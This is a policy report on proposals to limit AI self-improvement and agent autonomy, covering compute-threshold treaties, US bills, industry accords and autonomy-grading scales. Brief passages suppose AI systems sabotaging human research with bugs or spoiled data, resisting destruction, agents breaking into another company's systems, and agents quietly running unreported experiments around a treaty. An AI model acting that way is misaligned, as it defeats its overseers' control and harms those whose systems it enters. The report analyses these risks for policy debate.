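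People disagree about whether anyone can write a convincing argument. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators cannot yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, Common Dreams reports. Judging models one at a time could therefore produce "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on as before with official approval. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of crashes and test flights, but nobody has comparable experience with a model more capable than any before it. This makes the objection strong for now, and it applies to regulators' judgement as much as to companies'.

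### Whether companies are proposing rules they can live with

The critics suspect that AI companies ask for the regulation that burdens them least. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in Amodei's outline would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Häggström complains that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt it alone. Anthropic probably doesn't want to fall behind rivals that carry on. The competition-law problem does not explain the refusal, because a company that waits by itself has made no agreement with anyone.

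Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but complains that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry-written draft from October. The draft would have overridden certain state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking a dangerous model unless it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei's essay instead says that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that the government should be able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk.

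Bullock believes that people at Anthropic now regard the draft as a mistake, but he finds that account implausible. As a test, he proposes that someone write the bill the essay describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities as chief executive. Until such a bill exists, the October draft is better evidence of what the company will lobby for than the essay, which is better evidence of what Amodei says he wants.

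Some of what Dario Amodei says he wants would be expensive for Anthropic. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the new law. A government that could stop training runs could also hurt Anthropic far more than a two-week wait would. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the position on liability but doubts that risk assessments and audits would have much effect. He can't see how to write risk-report requirements that a determined company couldn't game, and he notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and another for its own use.

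Amodei tells those who want him to go further that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose the benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. The first reason only counts against stopping unilaterally. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, since his other two reasons would still apply.

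The fear of China does not rule out a modest slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. They learn partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to measure how much this has helped them. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The four months that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait would fit within that lead even if China did not slow down.

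A slowdown of many years would not fit, but Lifland thinks one is necessary because he doubts that anyone is close to knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Meanwhile, he welcomes the waiting period and wants a longer one. He would replace Amodei's safety thresholds with a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which a regulator could apply without first judging how dangerous each model is.

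## The case for drawing the line at computing power, research topics or capability

Lifland's cap on research computing power would apply equally to laboratories staffed by people and those run by agents. Advocates of much stricter rules think a law should work this way, because they fear the finished model and care little about who directed the work. They would restrict the size of training runs, the topics of research or the abilities of AI systems.

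*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes the fullest argument for drawing the line at computing power, research topics or capability. The paper points out that an automated process sets a model's billions of numerical weights, so developers don't write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can say with certainty why the resulting model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. A researcher who personally chose every experiment would face the same problem, and could still produce a superintelligence that she could neither understand nor control.

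On this view, an autonomy cap might delay the dangerous model but wouldn't prevent it, even if human approval never became a formality. The argument assumes that researchers won't learn how to make such a model reliably do what people intend before somebody builds it. Scher and colleagues offer some evidence for this, such as how easily users get around the safeguards on today's models, but say they don't fully defend the claim. Someone who expects human-directed research to solve the problem along the way has less reason to think autonomy is the wrong thing to regulate.

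The practical argument for regulating computing power is that it is easier to check than an agent's permissions, which nobody outside a company can see. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. An inspector who knows how many chips a laboratory has, and how long they ran, can at least work out the maximum size of its training runs.

### MIRI's draft treaty

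*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out such a rule in full. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that predicts human extinction from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose essentially the same agreement. The agreement relies on compute thresholds, which are legal triggers set by the number of calculations used to train a model.

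Under *Article IV* of the draft, anyone could train a model using fewer than 10²² operations (a one followed by 22 zeros) without telling anybody. For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government would have to notify a new International Superintelligence Agency in advance, hand over all the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't reply within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline. The agency could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

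The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations unless two-thirds of the agency's executive council authorised an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a lower limit of 10²³. The drafters call these numbers guesses and prefer to set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would require an exception.

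Limits on training alone would leave researchers free to find methods that get more from the same number of operations. *Article VIII* therefore restricts five kinds of research:

- better methods of creating frontier models, if they improve the models' abilities or the efficiency of developing, deploying or using AI
- ways to spread training over many sites or run it on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
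- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the agency would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to forbid banned research and punish people who did it.

A bank could keep using its coding agent for the overnight job on the payroll program, because the treaty doesn't limit how long an existing model may run or set how closely people must supervise it. Any large cluster of chips running the agent would have to be in a monitored facility, and the operator would have to switch the cluster off if inspectors couldn't rule out forbidden training. The agent's developer could also keep improving it within limits. Any training of a model made before the treaty counts as post-training, so each run could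 use up to 10²³ operations, with advance notice required above 10²². Prompting isn't a restricted method because it doesn't change the model's weights, and improving the harness presumably isn't either, for the same reason.

Suppose a researcher asks the same agent to find a training method that reaches the same scores with half the computing power. She reads every line and approves every command. The Beijing statement would probably allow this, since a person approves the work and helps with it. Under Article VIII it is restricted research, because it makes AI development more efficient. If the agency classified it as banned, her supervision would be no defence. The article lists "supervising" among the ways a government must not assist banned research. If the agency classified it as controlled, she could let the agent work all night, as long as the authorities could monitor and review the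 research.

Under this approach, companies could run today's agents with as little supervision as they liked, but they would have to do without the much better agents they expect to sell next year. Supporters of a narrow ban offer industry the opposite bargain. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful abilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

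### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, combines a compute threshold with a ban on certain abilities. Sanders almost certainly introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and Casar the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day, as The Standard reports. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* both date the introduction to 3 September. But in a release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported only an announcement.

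The Standard reports that the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. An earlier bill in Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, set its threshold at 10²⁶. The ban in MIRI's treaty starts at 10²⁴, so a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would breach the treaty but fall outside the Sanders–Casar pause.

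| Operations used to train a new model | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders–Casar pause |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Not covered |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance notice, with monitoring | Not covered |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Banned without an exception | Not covered |
| 10²⁵ and above | Banned without an exception | Paused until the department is staffed and has set its rules |

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. A business could presumably keep using a coding agent already on sale, but its developer couldn't retrain the underlying model, even under close supervision. If the final wording is as broad as The Standard's summary, the developer couldn't retrain it even to fix a security flaw. After the pause, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban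 artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably already match people at a broad range of tasks, so this wording might have outlawed products on sale. The release for the bill's introduction, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed people across "most domains". Both definitions also cover a system able to disempower humanity.

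The Standard reports that the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Casar said it would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" refers to autonomy, which the bill otherwise avoids, but it describes what a system can do rather than how anyone uses it. Like the Beijing statement, the bill might therefore restrict a capable commercial agent whatever its owner used it for. The restriction's reach would depend on how the bill defines helping, since even a coding agent that fixes a bug in training code helps a little.

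People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some could be banned from the AI industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company. Judging by the published summaries, researchers at AI companies have more to fear from this bill than from Khanna's, because its penalties cover forbidden development as well as deployment. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it anyway. In September, the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

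A ban on a capability is also hard to enforce in time. A regulator can test a finished model, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The bill would have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that a company might build one before officials noticed and that the system would not resist being destroyed. MIRI's researchers use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a regulator can measure it before anyone builds a dangerous model.

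### What a compute threshold misses

Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Suppose a model needed just over 10²⁴ operations when the treaty took effect, so nobody could legally train it. If the trend continued, an equally capable model would need about 3.3 × 10²³ a year later. After a little more than four years, it would need fewer than 10²², and anyone could train it without telling the agency.

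Less hardware would be needed as well. The treaty would not monitor sets of chips with a capacity up to roughly that of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full theoretical speed, those 16 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about a week to perform 10²². Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary operations roughly sevenfold, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

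This problem is the main reason Scher and colleagues give for restricting research. They think that without Article VIII, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. That may be impossible, and they consider it wrong even if it is possible. The published summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no general ban on research into algorithms. The department could lower its threshold, but if the trend continued, it would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of the same ability.

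A compute threshold also does not cover what existing models can do without further training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge early signs that progress increasingly depends on how much computing power a model uses while it runs. They argue that a halt must come before anyone trains a system that could substantially automate AI development, because such a system might find algorithms that make up for the missing hardware. If one already existed, governments would have to control the running of models too, which would require "more invasive measures". They were writing before Anthropic reported that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. It is debatable whether 26% under supervision is substantial automation, but it now looks doubtful that a halt would come early enough for their plan to work.

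Agents also weaken the enforcement of Article VIII. An existing agent could look for better training methods on legal chips and test them in runs too small to report. The treaty forbids this by topic, but inspectors who check only whether chips are training a model or running one would miss it. Scher and colleagues expect enforcement to be easier because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills for this research, so governments can interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This will help less as agents do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about it.

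### Officials as judges of ideas

A ban on research topics requires somebody to decide what an idea could be used for. Suppose a statistician finds a faster way to train the small model that her bank uses to detect fraud. If the method also speeds up the training of frontier models, it could come under Article VIII, even though she has never worked on such models. An official would have to judge from the mathematics whether it does, perhaps before anyone had tried the method on a large model.

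Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, but concede that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. They cite controls on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. The nuclear example also shows the legal risk in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy violates the right to free speech.

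The draft deals with uncertainty mainly by letting officials change the rules. If waiting posed a security risk, the agency's director-general could immediately move the boundary of restricted research for 30 days, after which the executive council would have to approve the change. This would help when a new technique didn't fit the old categories. The drafters note that AlphaGo, the leading AI system of 2016, doesn't fit neatly into today's division of AI work into pre-training, post-training and running the model. But a rule change could also make a research project illegal halfway through.

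One of the agreement's authors admitted in an online discussion that they don't have good answers about the details of Article VIII. A reader had suggested several tests, one of which would ban any system that works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. This test would allow a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it would probably ban a new coding agent, since banks and AI laboratories can use the same one.

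## The case against any legal limit on autonomy

Every proposal so far would restrict some part of AI development by law. The case against such a law draws on three arguments, though not everyone who makes one opposes regulation. Leading Republicans expect limits to give China the lead in AI. The law professor Peter Salib thinks a capable AI system would have good reason not to improve itself. Other sceptics doubt that agents' help with code amounts to self-improvement.

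### The race with China

House Speaker Mike Johnson said in March that America would win the AI race if "government resists the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Johnson said that people had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" from Congress, as Phifer (2026) reports in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*. He warned that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development, according to Murphy (2026) in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Johnson does support some AI legislation, and in March he also asked for a single national framework that would protect children and spare companies a patchwork of state rules.

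Applied to an autonomy cap, the argument is roughly that agents get more research done when they can work through the night without waiting for approval, so an American law would slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones. If each improvement also speeds up the next, a short delay could grow into a wide gap.

The strength of this objection depends on how long a limit would delay American laboratories. A delay of a few weeks would use up little of the six to seven months by which ChinaTalk thinks they lead. When Anthropic voluntarily keeps a new model out of its research for 14 days, Chinese laboratories gain the same 14 days they would gain if a law required it. Johnson nevertheless thinks that technology companies should largely police themselves, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*, so he presumably expects them to choose precautions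 that cause less delay than those Congress would choose.

The government has other ways to protect the lead. In November it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

### Self-policing under Trump

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In it, he credits America's lead partly to the country's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model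 for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

That clause limits what agencies can build on the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The scheme would also do little about self-improvement, because the 30 days count back from a release and a company could use a model in its own research for months before the government saw it. Outsiders could not read the terms at first. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

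Trump's next step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with him on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking other systems
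- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers requires a person to direct AI development. A company could leave its agents to build a new model for a month and still keep its promises, as long as its own monitoring worked. Companies also can't be sued or fined for breaking those promises, because the agreement is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump did call it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

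The signatories' reason for policing themselves is that companies need the trust of customers and the public. The incentive is real, since a bank won't buy an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Anthropic's 14-day wait also shows that a company will sometimes accept a small delay without a law requiring it. But the incentive is weaker when the damage falls on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when a careful company would fall behind a careless one. Even the signatories did not rule out legislation, writing that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law.

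### After the November elections

Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Johnson will lose the speakership. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned on a ban on recursive self-improvement, won his Senate race in Michigan.

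The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over only four Republicans. Hashim thought Trump might sign the bill because he hates losing and might blame the advisers who had steered him, and because AI companies would tone down their opposition.

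Trump's statements since then suggest the opposite. Before the election, he had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). After the election, he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Reports of his speech to Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation", which would leave him free to sign an American law. Business Standard gives the phrase as "robust regulation", which would leave him much less room to do so.

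Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* rates bipartisan measures as the most likely to pass, such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports, neither of which would limit self-improvement. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the veto threat in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* because it could push Congress towards lighter rules.

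The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, is closer to the subject. It deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November its Democratic sponsor released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

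The elections have made some federal AI law more likely, though audits and reporting requirements are more likely than a ban. Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans break with him, a ban on self-improvement will probably not come before his term ends in January 2029. The public seems less persuaded by the race with China than he is. In a September Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Attack of the Fanboy, 55% of Americans supported slowing AI development, and respondents put safety well ahead of global competitiveness.

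### Whether an AI system would choose to improve itself

People who worry about self-improvement have usually assumed that a capable AI system would pursue it unprompted, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that their own premises lead to the opposite conclusion. They believe that a very capable system could have any goal, that nobody knows how to give it the intended one, and that it would compete for resources whatever its goal. These are reasons for people to be wary of building a system more capable than themselves, and Salib thinks an AI system would have the same reasons to be wary of building its successor. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" to mean that the system would act as if it had wants and fears.

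Suppose a company trains an AI system to make paper clips and rewards it for each one. The system makes them by bending metal, so it may end up pursuing bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and ends up pursuing casting. It makes more paper clips, but by the original system's standards it is a failure, because it casts metal instead of bending it, and a dangerous rival, because it takes metal that the original would have bent.

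Researchers have seen the first half of this happen. In one experiment, an AI system trained to open chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce learned to pick up every key. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all, though half were useless. The paper-clip system couldn't prevent the problem by copying its goals into the successor, because training spreads learned goals across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. Even an exact copy might be no safer, because if the original's goal was to maximise the metal that it bent itself, the copy would also try to do all the bending.

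An AI system would have to recognise this danger to avoid it, and Salib expects systems to gain that ability early. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might not share their goals, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to make a more capable system reliably keep its maker's goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in that order, they will see the risk before they can improve themselves, and will wait until they can do so safely. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the systems can influence it.

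If Salib is right, a ban on AI systems that improve themselves on their own initiative would target something unlikely to happen. He would rather regulators focus on cyberattacks, deception and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. But he says his argument is no reason to avoid careful regulation.

The argument also doesn't cover people who order the improvement. An engineer at an AI laboratory can assign an agent to build a successor whether or not the agent wants one. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI to superhuman ability themselves, or run millions of human-level systems together to the same effect. He calls it "a serious danger" that they might improve AI with narrower tools that have no awareness of their own goals. Progress has sped up since 2024, with AI doing much of the work that researchers assign. This doesn't refute Salib's claim about what a system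 would choose for itself, but it makes the predicted plateau a poor reason to delay a law.

Salib's premises give some support to a ban on unsupervised work. If a system can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, an engineer who leaves it to work unsupervised can be even less sure that the successor will share hers. Salib also suggests that reluctant AI systems might sabotage human research by adding bugs to code or spoiling data. A laboratory that took this risk seriously would want someone to check its agents' work.

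### Whether help with code amounts to self-improvement

The remaining objection is that the companies' evidence shows little more than agents getting better at programming. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Any process of improvement needs a signal for which changes are better. An agent trying to make a training program faster can time it, but there is no similar measurement for choosing between two research questions, so somebody has to judge. Salvaggio argues that today's models can't produce equally good signals for every part of their own development.

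Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can check automatically. These gains don't show that the models have improved equally at work a computer can't check. He also expects a closed loop to run out of new ideas, and compares the result to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Agents in a swarm are usually copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same approaches.

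His best evidence is an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed at the research, because they didn't make good use of feedback or start again when an approach plainly wasn't working. The experiment, published in July 2026, covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents fail. But Anthropic's own comparisons point the same way, since its models rarely beat a researcher whose next step was already good.

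The trend gives sceptics less support. Anthropic's models have been getting better at suggesting a next step where a researcher had gone wrong. Salvaggio mentions a November prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months. The models tested in July failed to start again after a dead end, but later models may not have this limit, and Patel's prediction can be checked soon.

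Techzine, a technology news site, made a similar case in June, in reply to Anthropic's essay on AI building itself. It credits people with the advances that made language models useful, including harnesses, methods that let a model look things up, and longer reasoning before an answer. It calls Anthropic's evidence anecdotal and suspects the company of trying to keep rivals out of the market. The complaint about anecdotes is weaker now that METR has estimated that most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress comes from AI help. However, Anthropic commissioned that work and kept some of the evidence from being published. Techzine also makes a stricter claim, that no language model has been shown to improve itself repeatedly, and this still agrees with what the companies say.

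This doubt may not count against a ban, since supporters want one in place before any system can improve itself. Salvaggio's question about the "self" is a bigger problem for them. An agent that rewrites a harness, filters training data or speeds up a training program has improved part of an AI system, but not necessarily the model it runs on. A law would have to specify which of these counts as self-improvement, or a prosecutor could treat an ordinary bug fix as a step towards it.

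## Whether autonomy can be graded precisely enough for a law

To cap autonomy, a legislature would have to choose a level on some scale and define it clearly enough that two inspectors examining the same agent would agree on whether it exceeded the cap. Engineers have graded machines on scales of autonomy since the 1970s, and researchers have recently done the same for AI agents. Most of them wanted to help people design products, assess risks or follow progress, so they could leave readers to judge borderline cases that a criminal court would have to decide.

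### From undersea robots to cars and AI

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at MIT, published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. The computer lists options at level 2, also recommends one at level 3, and at level 4 selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts without approval but tells the person in time to stop it. From level 7 up, the computer does the whole job without waiting for anyone. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and reports only if it decides the person should know at level 9. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

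Grading by level works well for a single decision, such as whether a robot arm should grip a cable. A coding agent makes thousands of decisions in a night, which can be at different levels. If an agent runs tests freely but can't merge code until somebody approves, it is at level 7 or 8 for the tests and level 5 for the merge. Sheridan and two colleagues partly addressed this in 2000 by grading four functions separately, including gathering information and carrying out actions. A regulator who wanted one number for a whole run would still need a rule for combining the grades.

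The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a shorter scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes in its survey of ways to measure agents. At the lowest level, the system only makes recommendations. At the levels above, the human is in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, in roughly the usual senses of those terms.

The autonomy scale lawmakers know best is the one for cars, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. At level 0 the driver does everything, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 system either steers or controls the speed, and a level 2 system does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. At level 4 nobody has to take over, as long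 as the car stays within set limits, such as a mapped city. A level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted this scale for AI agents in 2025. Their level 1 agent automates a single task and their level 2 agent automates a range of tasks, with a person ready to take control at any time. A level 3 agent does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. A level 4 agent can do everything in certain circumstances but needs a person to oversee it in others, and a level 5 agent never needs oversight. A court would have to work out which decisions are "critical", since an agent has no equivalent of the moment when a car signals its driver to take the wheel.

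In 2023, Morris and colleagues graded AI by its role in relation to the user: a tool at level 1, a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert at level 4 and an "agent" at level 5. By "agent" they mean a fully autonomous system, which most of today's AI agents are not. They define a consultant as AI that takes a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it. Read literally, that definition includes any agent that a person starts, even if it then works alone for a week.

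### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has the scale that comes closest to something a regulator could apply. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, and grades it by what the user still does. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Division of work | Control the user must have | Examples |
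|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | The user can take over or hand back any part | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa |
| L3, consultant | The agent does most of the work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Ways of giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
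| L4, approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Approval requests, on conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus, SWE-agent |
| L5, observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy is separate from capability, meaning how well an agent performs. They illustrate this with a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at all five levels of autonomy. At L1 she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms. At L2 she does the data analysis and gives the agent the reports to read. At L3 the agent runs the project but asks her which areas to explore further. At L4 it asks her only for things such as a password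 and approval of the report's format. At L5 she only receives the report.

This separation makes an autonomy cap conceivable, because a law could restrict how people run an agent and leave the agent itself legal. But it also means the level describes a particular set-up, not the product. A programmer who grants a coding agent its permissions in advance may move it from L3 to L4 without installing anything.

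The line between L4 and L5 is especially easy to blur. An L4 agent seeks approval in situations that the user can specify, and the user could specify hardly any. Feng and colleagues make a related point about companies' safety tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself. An L5 agent might pass such a test where an L4 agent fails, but the two pose similar risks if the L4 agent needs only one simple approval to earn the money.

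A high autonomy level doesn't necessarily mean great danger. Among high-level agents, Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist is a 2024 research prototype that carries out machine-learning research from idea to written paper. A ban on L5 agents in AI development would have covered The AI Scientist, even though it is much weaker than the agents laboratories now run at lower levels.

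People who study these scales disagree about whether any system has reached the top level. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues place two systems at the top level, and nearly every commercial coding agent would qualify for the top of Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale if it were read literally. A law against "fully autonomous agents" could therefore ban no existing systems, a few prototypes, or most commercial coding agents.

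Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be an AI system, since they define the user as whoever makes the initial request. An agent that checked every step with a second agent could count as L2 with no human involved. A law that borrowed the scale would have to require a human user and specify how far down a chain of agents that person's involvement had to reach.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, which could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company, could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. The certificate would apply only to the tools, model and surroundings that the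 developer described.

They propose testing agents with an assisted evaluation. The certifier first has the agent attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is L5. If not, someone starts approving or rejecting its actions, as an L4 user would, and then gives progressively more help until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This test still partly measures capability. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and an agent solves 80% of the tasks unaided and 92% with approvals, which makes it L4. If the developer gave the agent a better model and it then solved 91% unaided, it would become L5, although nobody had changed its permissions. A certifier could also turn an L5 agent into an L4 agent by choosing harder tasks. The test does work for agents with firm limits, because an agent that always stops and waits for approval would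 fail the unaided round however capable it was. Feng and colleagues call these early ideas, and a law would need to specify the tasks and the success rate.

A certificate would suit a product that changes a few times a year better than a laboratory's internal agents. The developer would have to renew it whenever an agent got new tools or a new environment, because either can change how the agent deals with its user. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker renewal for minor updates. But engineers at an AI laboratory can add a tool in an afternoon, and may do so many times while building one model.

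### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

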